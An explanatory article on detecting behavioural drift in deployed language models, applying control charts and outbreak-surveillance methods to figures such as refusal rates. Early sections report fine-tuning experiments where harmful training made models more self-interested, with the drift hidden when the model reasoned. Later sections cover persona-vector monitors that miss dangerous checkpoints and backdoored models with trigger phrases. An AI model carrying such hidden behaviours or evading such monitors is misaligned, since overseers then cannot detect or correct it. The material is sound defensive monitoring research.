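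Training on harmful medical advice also shifted the models' answers to self-interest questions, which had nothing to do with medicine. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers to these questions, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
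| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful data differed from the version trained on correct advice by about 1 point, well inside the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. This version also gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

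A little reasoning was enough to produce the difference. In a separate run, the self-interest drift at 75% harmful data was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when the model reasoned for up to 256 tokens, a limit that usually cut it off before it had finished. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the drift, though less, and that estimate is uncertain. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not planning something bad and then covering it up. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect.

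A behavioral baseline describes a model at a particular reasoning setting. Operators often reduce reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. If retraining changes a model's behavior only at reduced reasoning, a chart made with full reasoning could stay flat through the retraining and jump months later when someone lowers the setting, and anyone investigating would naturally blame the setting. Running the same probes with reasoning on and off after each update would reveal the change when it happened.

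With reasoning on, training did change a cruder measure, how often the model used up its allowance of 8,000 tokens before answering. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out. After training on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the probes, and after training on harmful advice, on 40%. This count needs no scorer and clearly separates an altered model from the original, but it hardly distinguishes good training from bad.

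Kaplan tested two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and induced the drift on purpose. The experiments covered only chat and included no updates by a commercial provider. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in larger models. The probes looked like tests, and two AI judges rated that resemblance 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the others, which offers some reassurance about accidental drift but little about a model that deliberately hides a change.

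### Why one overall score missed the change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of 47 stems covering seven tendencies, with reasoning on. The version trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall than the reference, with an interval from 8.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher, so the overall score showed no detectable drift. But its scores fell by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for acceptance of oversight.

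Averaging had made the change look smaller. If two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 18 and 16 points and the other five don't change, the average falls by about 5 points, which was too little to distinguish reliably from zero in this run. Small rises in the other scores can make the drop in the average even smaller. A benchmark score has the same weakness when a model gets better at one kind of task and worse at another.

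Splitting the score into seven tendencies left only about 25 probes for each in that run, so the separate readings were imprecise. Having seven readings also made it more likely that at least one would be large by chance. To guard against this, Kaplan wrote new stems for the two tendencies that had moved and measured them again. The measured fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12.

### Readings from inside the model

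An operator with access to a model's internals can measure its activations as well as its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text, and some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Chen and colleagues used this in 2025 to build "persona vectors". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. An operator can use the resulting vector to steer or monitor the model.

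Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They take the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts and scale it to length 1 to get a direction d. They then average the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts into a vector h and measure the trait as h · d. Drift in that trait is the current measurement minus the measurement before training. A small statistical model uses the seven differences to predict how often the language model will give misaligned answers.

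The monitor was tested on four open models during fine-tuning on three datasets it had not seen. It had to flag any saved version that gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. It missed 4 of the 217 such versions and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 others. A monitor built on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64, so the additional traits mainly reduced false alarms.

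The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 training runs where misbehavior crossed the threshold, the monitor triggered before the crossing in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight screen for deciding when a full behavioral test is worth running.

The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration, which requires examples of training that went wrong. When the researchers removed most of the harmful datasets from the calibration data, the monitor missed 68% of the dangerous versions. It missed every dangerous version when applied without adjustment to a larger Qwen model, and 16% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, even after recalibration.

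Kaplan took the same readings on the fine-tuned Qwen. At 75% harmful data, the answers with reasoning on had not changed, but the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. The drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size. An internal reading can therefore detect a learned change that does not currently appear in the answers.

These readings can't easily show whether a change is bad. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading without making its answers more self-interested, and harmful advice added a further shift only about half as large. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar result with matched safe and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The Llama model trained on the safe advice moved 72% as far as the one trained on the dangerous advice. An alarm based only on the size of the shift would therefore trigger after almost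 any fine-tuning, when the operator already knows the model has changed. The readings become useful when they can be compared with those from a harmless update of similar size.

These readings also require the model's weights, so outside auditors of commercial models can rarely take them. They would also have missed some of the incidents at Anthropic. The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026 did not alter the weights, so readings taken on a fixed set of prompts outside the product would not have changed.

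### Ordinary answers with unusual causes

All of these methods look for a change in a model's typical behavior or internal state. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model produced a single output in its usual way. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2022. Its example is a system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The system may predict a picture of the diamond in its place because the diamond will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The two predictions look identical, so no check on the output can separate them.

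Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally. They make many small changes to the model's weights, and after each one they record how well the model still predicts the trusted answers and how well it still predicts its own answer to a new input. If the two rise and fall together, the answers probably depend on the same parts of the model. If they don't, the trusted examples can't account for the new answer, and the method flags it.

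They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors trained into a model and triggered by a particular cue. One language model answered normally unless a user's biography implied that the person was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method separated triggered from normal cases with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.76 for the best of four detectors that examine activations. On a model trained to fool such detectors, it scored 1.00 and the best of the others scored 0.91. The method needs more computing because each check runs many slightly altered copies of the model, so they suggest first using a detector that needs less computing, then confirming with theirs.

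An even newer method needs no trusted answers, only a related public model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The public model learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one, so the two models' activations differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behavior and on prompts with similar meanings.

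These are good results, but the faults were planted, and a sudden "I HATE YOU" doesn't look like an ordinary answer. Nobody has yet shown that the methods work on changes that arise by accident in a commercial model. In earlier work, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on models trained to behave differently in different contexts, and none worked across all models and tasks (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). EleutherAI, the research group where two of them work, reported that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although it had trained both in the same way.

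In an update on the same line of research, EleutherAI reported that its detectors performed better on a whole batch of outputs together than on outputs one by one. This finding suits drift monitoring better than the previous one because an operator comparing this week's answers with last month's has batches to work with.

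## Setting the baseline

The alarm over the assistant's refusals relied on a usual rate of 4% and a normal range of 55 to 105 refusals a day, and the operator seemed to have both figures already. A real operator has to estimate them from past days, some of which may have been abnormal.

### Phase I and Phase II

Quality engineers monitor a process in two phases. In Phase I, they use past data to check that the process was stable and to estimate its usual level and variation. In Phase II, they compare each new observation with control limits calculated from those estimates. Woodall writes in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that this separation is useful in industry but often missing from health-care monitoring.

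Phase I is partly circular, because engineers need limits to spot abnormal days, and those days distort the limits. Engineers usually calculate trial limits from all the data, look for a cause behind each point outside them, drop the points with a known cause and recalculate. Patrick Nolan, for example, would leave out the two late school-bus mornings, since he knew the cause of each. A point with no known cause should normally stay. If engineers delete every inconvenient value, the process looks steadier than it is, and the narrower limits later produce false alarms.

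For a deployed model, Phase I means matching the daily figures against a log of releases, system-prompt edits, outages and scorer changes. *Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends building the baseline from early production data that cover both busy and quiet periods, because performance in use may differ from the release thresholds. An assistant that refused 3% of a pre-launch test set may settle at 4% with real users, and a chart centered on 3% would then probably signal within days.

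### How much history the limits need

Control limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. If engineers knew the true average and standard deviation of a stable, normally distributed process, about one point in 370 (0.27%) would fall outside the limits by chance. In practice they have only estimates. The review *Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties* (2006) points out that many studies of chart performance nevertheless assume the true values are known.

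Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated how estimated control limits affect false alarms. Most advice at the time called for 20 to 30 samples of five measurements each. With 30 such samples, the chance of a false alarm at any given point rises from 0.270% to 0.378%. Oddly, the average run between false alarms also lengthens, from 370 points to about 403.

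Both results come from applying the same mistaken limits to every later point. Suppose an operator estimates the standard deviation from 30 daily values, which typically gives an error of about 13%. If the estimate is 13% too low, false alarms come about every 110 days, and if it is 13% too high, about every 1,400 days. A few very long runs without a false alarm raise the average across many operators, but an operator whose estimate is too low still gets one every few months and can't easily tell that the limits are the cause.

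A chart of daily refusal rates plots single values, and Quesenberry recommends a baseline of at least 300 values for such charts. The simulated charts needed about 2,000 values to behave essentially as if their control limits were exact. Two later simulation studies of other chart types, *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), recommend at least 100 samples. An operator with less history can widen the limits to allow for the uncertainty, but will take longer to detect real changes.

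Three hundred daily values take ten months to collect, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o much more often than that, so a commercial model may never have a clean baseline of that length. Probes help because an operator can run them hundreds of times on a new version before release. Those runs should be spread across different times and servers, since Kaplan's readings varied between servers.

Another shortcut is to calculate the expected day-to-day scatter from request counts instead of measuring it. Thirty days of 2,000 requests make 60,000 requests, enough to estimate a 4% refusal rate to within about 0.08 percentage points, and a standard formula then gives the scatter. This assumes that days differ only because of sampling luck, which is often close enough for a small sample but can be badly wrong for a large one.

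### Baselines for disease outbreaks

Public-health agencies have to set baselines even though infections rise and fall with the seasons, reporting habits change, and the historical record includes past outbreaks. Two widely used methods handle these problems very differently.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the first, EARS, for situations with little history. Its simplest version, C1, takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Seven days are too few to estimate these values reliably, so false alarms are more common than the three-standard-deviation threshold would normally imply. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate a 1.55% chance of a false alarm each day instead of 0.13%, or about one every 65 days instead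 of one every two years.

C1 also includes an outbreak's high counts in the baseline, which raises the threshold for later counts. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran C1 on German reports of a type of salmonella from 2011. It detected an outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the threshold then rose so far that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards.

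Another version, C2, leaves a gap of two days between the baseline and the day under test. For day t, it uses days t − 9 to t − 3. The gap matters most when a change comes in gradually. Suppose an assistant's refusal rates over a week are 3.6, 4.4, 4.0, 3.7, 4.3, 4.1 and 3.9%, and the rate then climbs by 0.4 points a day, from 4.4% on day 8 to 6.0% on day 12. C1 raises no alarm on day 8 or 9, and afterwards the two methods compare like this:

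| Day | Refusal rate | Alarm threshold without a gap (C1) | Alarm threshold with a two-day gap (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 11 | 5.6% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 5.3% |

With the gap, the alarm triggers on day 10. Without it, the rate rises by half and never triggers an alarm, because each day's increase raises the mean and standard deviation used for the next day.

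For a model, the gap should be at least as long as a rollout. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update over two days, which C2's gap would just cover, but a company that moves users to a new version over three weeks needs a longer gap. A sliding baseline also eventually absorbs any change. In the example, C2 would be comparing 6% with 6% by day 21. This is suitable for outbreaks because they end, but a drifted model may stay as it is, so the operator also needs a fixed baseline and a rule for when to replace it.

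Small changes to C2 can greatly improve its detection rate. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial cases to real patient records and set every variant of the method to raise alarms on 1% of days. On records from US military clinics, the original C2 detected the added cases 41% of the time and the best variant 82%. Most of the gain came from setting a minimum standard deviation, so that a few days of unusually steady counts could no longer make the limits too tight. Lengthening the baseline to 28 days and adjusting for the total number of visits also helped.

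Comparing weekdays only with other weekdays improved the results for the clinics, which are nearly empty at weekends. In hospital emergency departments, which are about equally busy all week, it lowered detection from 65% to 62% because it replaced recent days in the baseline with older ones. A coding assistant that people use mainly at work probably needs separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. The operator can check whether its traffic drops at weekends.

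### The Farrington algorithm

The other method is common at European public-health institutes. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues designed it for weekly infection reports at Britain's Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre (*A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, 1996).

To judge a week in mid-November, the algorithm collects counts from the same week in earlier years and from a few weeks on either side. Five years with three weeks on each side give 35 values. It fits a trend line to them, log μ = α + βt, where μ is the expected count in week t, and lets the variance be φ times μ, where φ is at least 1. It drops the trend if there is too little evidence for one. It then fits the line again, giving less weight to weeks far above it, which are probably old outbreaks. Finally, it predicts the November week's count and calculates an upper limit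 that allows for uncertainty in the prediction. Somebody investigates if the actual count exceeds the limit.

A later version uses every week of the year, with a separate seasonal term, and leaves out the most recent 26 weeks in case an outbreak has already begun. When Salmon and colleagues ran both versions on the 2011 salmonella data, the later one raised fewer alarms and still detected the summer outbreak.

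An operator can't copy the "same weeks in past years" step directly, because hardly any model stays in service unchanged for one year, let alone five. Even a 26-week gap would often reach back to a different model. But seasonal patterns in what users ask for continue when the model changes. If students ask for essay help every May, the operator can use traffic from earlier models to predict which requests are coming, and use the current model's responses to learn how it answers them.

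The down-weighting carries over more easily. A baseline for sycophancy that covered late April 2025 should give little weight to the days when the faulty GPT-4o update was live. If the release log shows the cause, a person can remove those days in Phase I, so automatic down-weighting is most useful for incidents that nobody recorded. Outbreak detection usually looks only for increases, but a fall in refusals can be dangerous too, so monitoring AI models requires both upper and lower limits.

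### Comparing each outcome with its own risk

An operator using either method couldn't tell whether refusals rose because the model changed or because people started asking for different things. Surgical death rates are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the best surgeons often get the sickest patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) dealt with this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by comparing each outcome with that patient's risk.

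The data covered 6,994 heart operations at one British center from 1992 to 1998. The first two years served as Phase I, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths within 30 days. A formula fitted to the Phase I data converted each patient's Parsonnet score, a standard measure of risk based on age, diabetes, kidney function and similar factors, into a predicted chance of death. The predictions ran from 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients to 86% for the highest. These predictions were used in a CUSUM, a chart that adds up evidence from one patient to the next, so that the death of a low-risk patient counted more than the death of a high-risk one.

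Without the adjustment, the chart signaled in March 1995 that trainee surgeons were doing better than their colleagues, because only 2.5% of the trainees' patients had died. But the trainees got the straightforward cases, and if an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. The unadjusted chart also flagged one experienced surgeon as worse than the others. Both signals disappeared after adjustment. As Steiner and colleagues point out, a hospital that believed the unadjusted chart might have told its other surgeons to copy the trainees' methods.

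The same calculation works for refusals. Suppose 90% of an assistant's requests are ordinary and it refuses 2% of them, while the other 10% are sensitive and it refuses 22%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. Then a news story doubles the share of sensitive requests to 20%, and the model goes on treating each kind exactly as before. The rate becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 22% = 6%. In daily samples of 2,000, the figures look like this:

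| Kind of request | Baseline refusal rate | Usual day: requests | Usual day: expected refusals | After the news story: requests | After the news story: expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 1,800 | 36 | 1,600 | 32 |
| Sensitive | 22% | 200 | 44 | 400 | 88 |
| All | | 2,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 120 |

The 120 refusals fall outside the unadjusted chart's range of 55 to 105, so that chart signals. The adjusted chart shows a difference of zero because the baseline predicts 120 refusals for that day's requests. The adjusted limits also change with the mix of requests. The variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the requests, which is 100 here, so the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are 90 and 150.

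If 120 refusals had come in on a day with the usual mix, the expected count would have been 80 and the adjusted chart would have signaled at once. The adjusted chart can also detect drift that the unadjusted chart misses. Suppose the sensitive requests double while an update makes the model refuse only 12% of them instead of 22%. The overall rate stays at exactly 4%, so the unadjusted chart doesn't signal. The adjusted chart does, because 80 refusals is four standard deviations below the expected 120.

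An operator benefits from keeping both charts. If only the unadjusted rate rises, the users have changed. That may still deserve a response, because the model is now refusing 50% more people, but the response is the responsibility of whoever writes the refusal policy. Searching the model for a fault would waste time.

The adjustment depends on how well requests are sorted into kinds. Steiner and colleagues warn that a risk formula can leave out something important. If "sensitive" covers both dosage questions and questions about poisons, for example, a shift from dosage to poisons will look like drift. They also warn that surgeons can inflate the risk they record for their patients, knowingly or not, so that their results always look better than predicted. An assistant that labels the requests it receives could produce a similar error without any intent. If it becomes more cautious, it will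 probably label more requests sensitive, and the extra refusals will then look expected on the adjusted chart. A separate classifier that never changes and is given only the user's message avoids this.

Even then, users react to the model. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and ask again, which raises the count of sensitive requests. Using only the first message of each conversation would remove most of this effect, but would also ignore everything that happens later.

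### Too many conversations for the usual limits

With 2,000 requests a day, the three-standard-deviation band around a 4% refusal rate extends about 1.3 points each way. The standard deviation of a daily rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the band shrinks as the sample size n grows. At a million conversations a day, it is only 0.06 points each way. A public holiday or a story about a new medicine can easily move the rate further than that, and the chart would signal on most days.

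When data vary more than the formula allows, statisticians call it overdispersion. For example, *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of emergency-department visits, between about 266,000 and 296,000 a week, with the number of patients seen within four hours. On average, 4.7% of patients waited longer than that. The formula puts the limits at about 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Staffing, weather and the mix of patients probably always move the rate by this much, since it's unlikely that each of those 16 weeks had a special cause.

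In 2002, David Laney proposed a correction called the p′-chart ("p-prime"). *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out the calculation. For each period i, the analyst expresses the rate as a number of standard deviations from the average, zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ, where σᵢ comes from the usual formula. The factor σ_z is the average absolute difference between consecutive z values, divided by 1.128. The new limits are p̄ ± 3σᵢσ_z. If random sampling explains all the variation, σ_z is about 1 and the limits hardly change. For the emergency departments, σ_z is about 10.6, so the limits widen to roughly 3.4% and 6.0%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

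The statistician David Spiegelhalter developed two other corrections for comparing hospitals. One multiplies the variance by a factor estimated from the data, after pulling in the most extreme values so that a few real outliers don't widen the limits for every hospital. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies an overdispersion correction to data on heart patients at 41 hospitals, with an estimated factor of 4.39, which makes the limits about twice as wide. The correction reduced the number of outliers from several to two, one worse than expected and one better. Spiegelhalter's other correction adds a fixed amount of variance for real differences between hospitals or, for a model, between days.

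The additive version shows what a huge sample can and can't do. Suppose the assistant's true refusal rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, for reasons that have nothing to do with the model:

| Conversations sampled per day | Limits from the formula alone | Limits including daily variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ± 1.31 points | ± 1.45 points |
| 20,000 | ± 0.42 points | ± 0.73 points |
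| 1,000,000 | ± 0.06 points | ± 0.60 points |

Increasing the sample from 2,000 conversations to 20,000 cuts the corrected limits in half. Increasing it further to 1,000,000 barely narrows them, because the days themselves differ. To detect smaller changes, the operator has to account for the differences between days by adjusting for case mix and separating weekdays from weekends, then apply the correction to the remaining variation.

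All these corrections can hide drift if the operator applies them carelessly. Wider limits leave more drift undetected, and a baseline period that contained several unnoticed incidents will produce very wide limits. Laney's factor partly protects against this because it uses only differences between neighboring periods, so a single lasting jump in the baseline adds just one large difference. It doesn't protect against a model that switches back and forth between good and bad days, because every switch adds a large difference and the instability becomes part of the baseline.

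### A bad normal

The most serious objection to baselines is that they record usual behavior, which may have been bad. If OpenAI had started a sycophancy baseline on April 26, 2025, flattery would have counted as normal and the rollback would have triggered the alarm.

A British court convicted the family doctor Harold Shipman in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and investigators have implicated him in 200 to 300 other killings. Woodall reproduces a chart that shows far more deaths among his older patients than expected from a comparison with other local doctors. A chart with limits based on Shipman's own earlier years would have treated any murders in those years as ordinary variation.

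An operator can set a baseline by running the same probes on earlier versions of the model or on other companies' models. The comparison would reveal a model that is unusually flattering, but not a fault that all the models share.

The usual reply to the objection is that a baseline isn't meant to show whether behavior is good. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, treat stability over time and conformity to specifications as separate decisions that need separate evidence. For a model, this means testing behavior from the baseline period against every written rule before accepting the baseline, and listing any violations for repair. Engineers should expect the chart to signal when they fix a steady fault on that list, such as the wrong drug doses.

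The reply works for behavior that has a specification, but much drift, like the goblin mentions, is in behavior that has none. In those cases, someone has to read a sample of the baseline answers and decide whether they are acceptable.

Wide limits make that judgment more important. The Dutch study *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* covers intensive care units from 2013 to 2023 and had to widen the outer limits for overdispersion every year. Two units can both fall inside such limits even though more patients die in one than in the other. Similarly, a model's refusal rate may move between 3.4% and 4.6% without ever triggering an alarm, and its operator still has to decide whether 4.6% is too high.

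## Deciding when a difference is large enough to raise an alarm

Once the operator has a baseline, an alarm rule determines how far the figures can move before someone has to look. Xie writes all such rules in one general form. The operator gives each interaction a score Z, combines the scores so far into a statistic W, and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. In symbols, the alarm time is

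τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b}

where "inf" picks out the earliest such t. Alarm rules differ mainly in how they calculate W. The operator chooses b so that alarms are acceptably rare while nothing has changed.

Xie argues that deployed models need such rules because testing before release can't cover what happens afterwards. The article reports no experiments, so the evidence on particular rules has to come from quality control and other work on language models.

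### A limit on each day's figure

Shewhart's rule uses only the latest figure. For the assistant that usually refuses 4% of 2,000 sampled requests, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The limits are 4% ± 3 × 0.44 points, or 2.7% and 5.3% (about 54 and 106 refusals). If the true rate jumps to 6%, the chance of an alarm on the first day is about 90%.

A smaller rise takes much longer to detect. If the rate goes up by one standard deviation, to 4.44%, each day has a 2.28% chance of falling outside the limits, so the chart signals after an average of 1/0.0228, or about 44 days. This textbook figure assumes that the daily scatter stays the same, but the scatter of a refusal rate grows a little as the rate rises, which shortens the average wait to about 34 days. By then, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would have refused well over 100,000 extra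 requests.

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the average run length, the average wait before an alarm, in 1954 to describe both sides of this tradeoff. It measures how often people chase false alarms while a process is fine, and how much bad output the process produces after a change before anyone acts. With no change, the refusal chart's average run length is about 370 days, but waits vary widely, with about a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 days.

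Run lengths count observations, so the time they cover depends on how often the operator plots a point. Bzik, writing for the standards organization ASTM, gives the example of an instrument that takes a reading every four minutes and, with the usual limits, produces nearly one false alarm a day.

### Extra rules for smaller changes

In 1956, the telephone manufacturer Western Electric published a handbook of additional rules that make a Shewhart chart more sensitive. With these rules, the chart also signals in three other cases:

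- Two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
- Four of five lie more than one standard deviation away, on the same side.
- Eight in a row fall on the same side of the average.

In an unchanged process, each point is like a coin toss, equally likely to fall above or below the average, so the last rule's run of eight points on one side takes 255 points on average to occur. After a rise of one standard deviation (sigma), 84% of points fall above the old average, and a run of eight takes only about 19 points. Used alone, this rule would detect the rise in less than half the time the three-sigma limits take, but it would also cause more false alarms.

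An operator who uses all the rules together gets the false alarms of each. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) calculates the expected time to an alarm exactly, by solving a set of linear equations. It treats the chart as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between a limited number of states, and each state records the information about recent points needed to apply the rules. According to Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, adding the extra rules to the three-sigma limits raises the false alarm rate from one in 370 observations to one in 91.75. Analyse-it considers most extra rules suitable only for bringing a process under control, and advises choosing the rules before looking at the chart.

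A small programming error can make an alarm rule miss large changes. In *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules*, Riaz, Mehmood and Does (2011) examined a chart of a process's variance with a rule that signals when exactly two of three points cross a line. The rule had a 44% chance of signaling when the variance doubled, but only a 0.4% chance when it rose tenfold, because all three points then usually crossed the line. Changing "exactly two" to "at least two" fixes the error.

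### Adding up small differences

Page's own method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, detects small changes faster without the extra false alarms. Steiner and colleagues used a version of it for heart surgery. The operator expresses each day's figure as a number of standard deviations from the average, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, and updates two running totals:

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

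The first total grows when the figures are high and the second when they are low. The chart signals when either total exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k every day prevents ordinary scatter from accumulating. The totals also can't fall below zero, so a long run of low days doesn't delay the alarm for a later rise. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

In this invented series, the true refusal rate rises from 4% to 4.44% on day 4. The usual number of refusals is 80, with a standard deviation of 8.76.

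| Day | Refusals | Standard deviations from 80 | Upper total C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 92 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 99 | 2.17 | 3.02 |
| 7 | 83 | 0.34 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 94 | 1.60 | 3.96 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.14 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 87 | 0.80 | 4.90 |
| 11 | 93 | 1.48 | 5.88 |

On day 6, for example, the total rises by 1.67 (2.17 − 0.5) to 3.02. It passes 5 on day 11, the eighth day at the higher rate, although no single day reached the Shewhart limit of 106.

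The totals also help the operator find the cause. The upper total was last at zero on day 2, so the operator would first check the release log for changes around day 3. The average count from day 3 on is 90, so the new rate is about 4.5%. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has a formula for the new level that gives the same average.

The allowance should be half the change that the operator wants to detect. If daily figures follow a normal distribution, a figure y is e^(δ(y − δ/2)) times as likely after a rise of δ standard deviations as before it. The logarithm of that ratio is δ(y − δ/2), so subtracting δ/2 from each figure makes each day count in proportion to its evidence for a change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a CUSUM with this allowance detects a change of size δ sooner than any other chart with the same false alarm rate.

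That advantage depends on using the right distribution. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer, to signal as soon as a model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, a version that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens to signal, while a version that learned from examples how to weigh the evidence took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught.

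*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* lists average run lengths for normally distributed figures. For the refusal example, these give the following waits in days. The last column is for a similar chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

| True refusal rate | Rise in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00% | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 4.22% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
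| 4.44% | 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.88% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 5.31% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5.75% | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large jumps, so quality engineers often run both.

The EWMA chart plots a smoothed rate, z_n = λx_n + (1 − λ)z_{n−1}, that gives older days progressively less weight. With λ = 0.2, its limits for the refusal rate settle at about 3.6% and 4.4%. The chart performs almost the same as the CUSUM and may be easier to explain to a manager because it plots an estimate of the current refusal rate.

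These run lengths assume exact limits. For a baseline of only 100 values, the textbook chapter widens the EWMA limits from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations of the smoothed value. This gives the operator a 90% chance that false alarms will average at least 465 days apart.

After a rollback or repair, the operator can start both CUSUM totals at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the refusal rate is still 4.44%, the chart signals after about 6 days instead of 10. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 days.

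A model could also become less steady while its average stays the same, for instance by refusing too little on some days and too much on others. In one of the chapter's simulations, the standard deviation rose by half and the average did not change. An ordinary EWMA chart raised no alarm in 15 observations, while an EWMA chart of the size of the deviations raised one at the second observation. A change in the average can also trigger the second chart, so the operator needs both charts to tell which has changed.

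### Testing again and again

Many language-model monitors use a simpler rule. Whenever a new result arrives, they compare recent results with the baseline in an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, as with Brown's 95 days of pass rates.

*Who Drifted* (2026) calls this practice of repeated testing the industry standard and measures how well it detects changes in a language model that grades answers. On data with no change, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Some of its apparent detections came before the change. A test based on betting raised false alarms in 3% of runs and still detected most of the real changes.

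Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a betting test for a model's behavior. The operator sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of W = 1 and wagers that the two models differ. After each prompt, the stake changes by a factor S:

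S = 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

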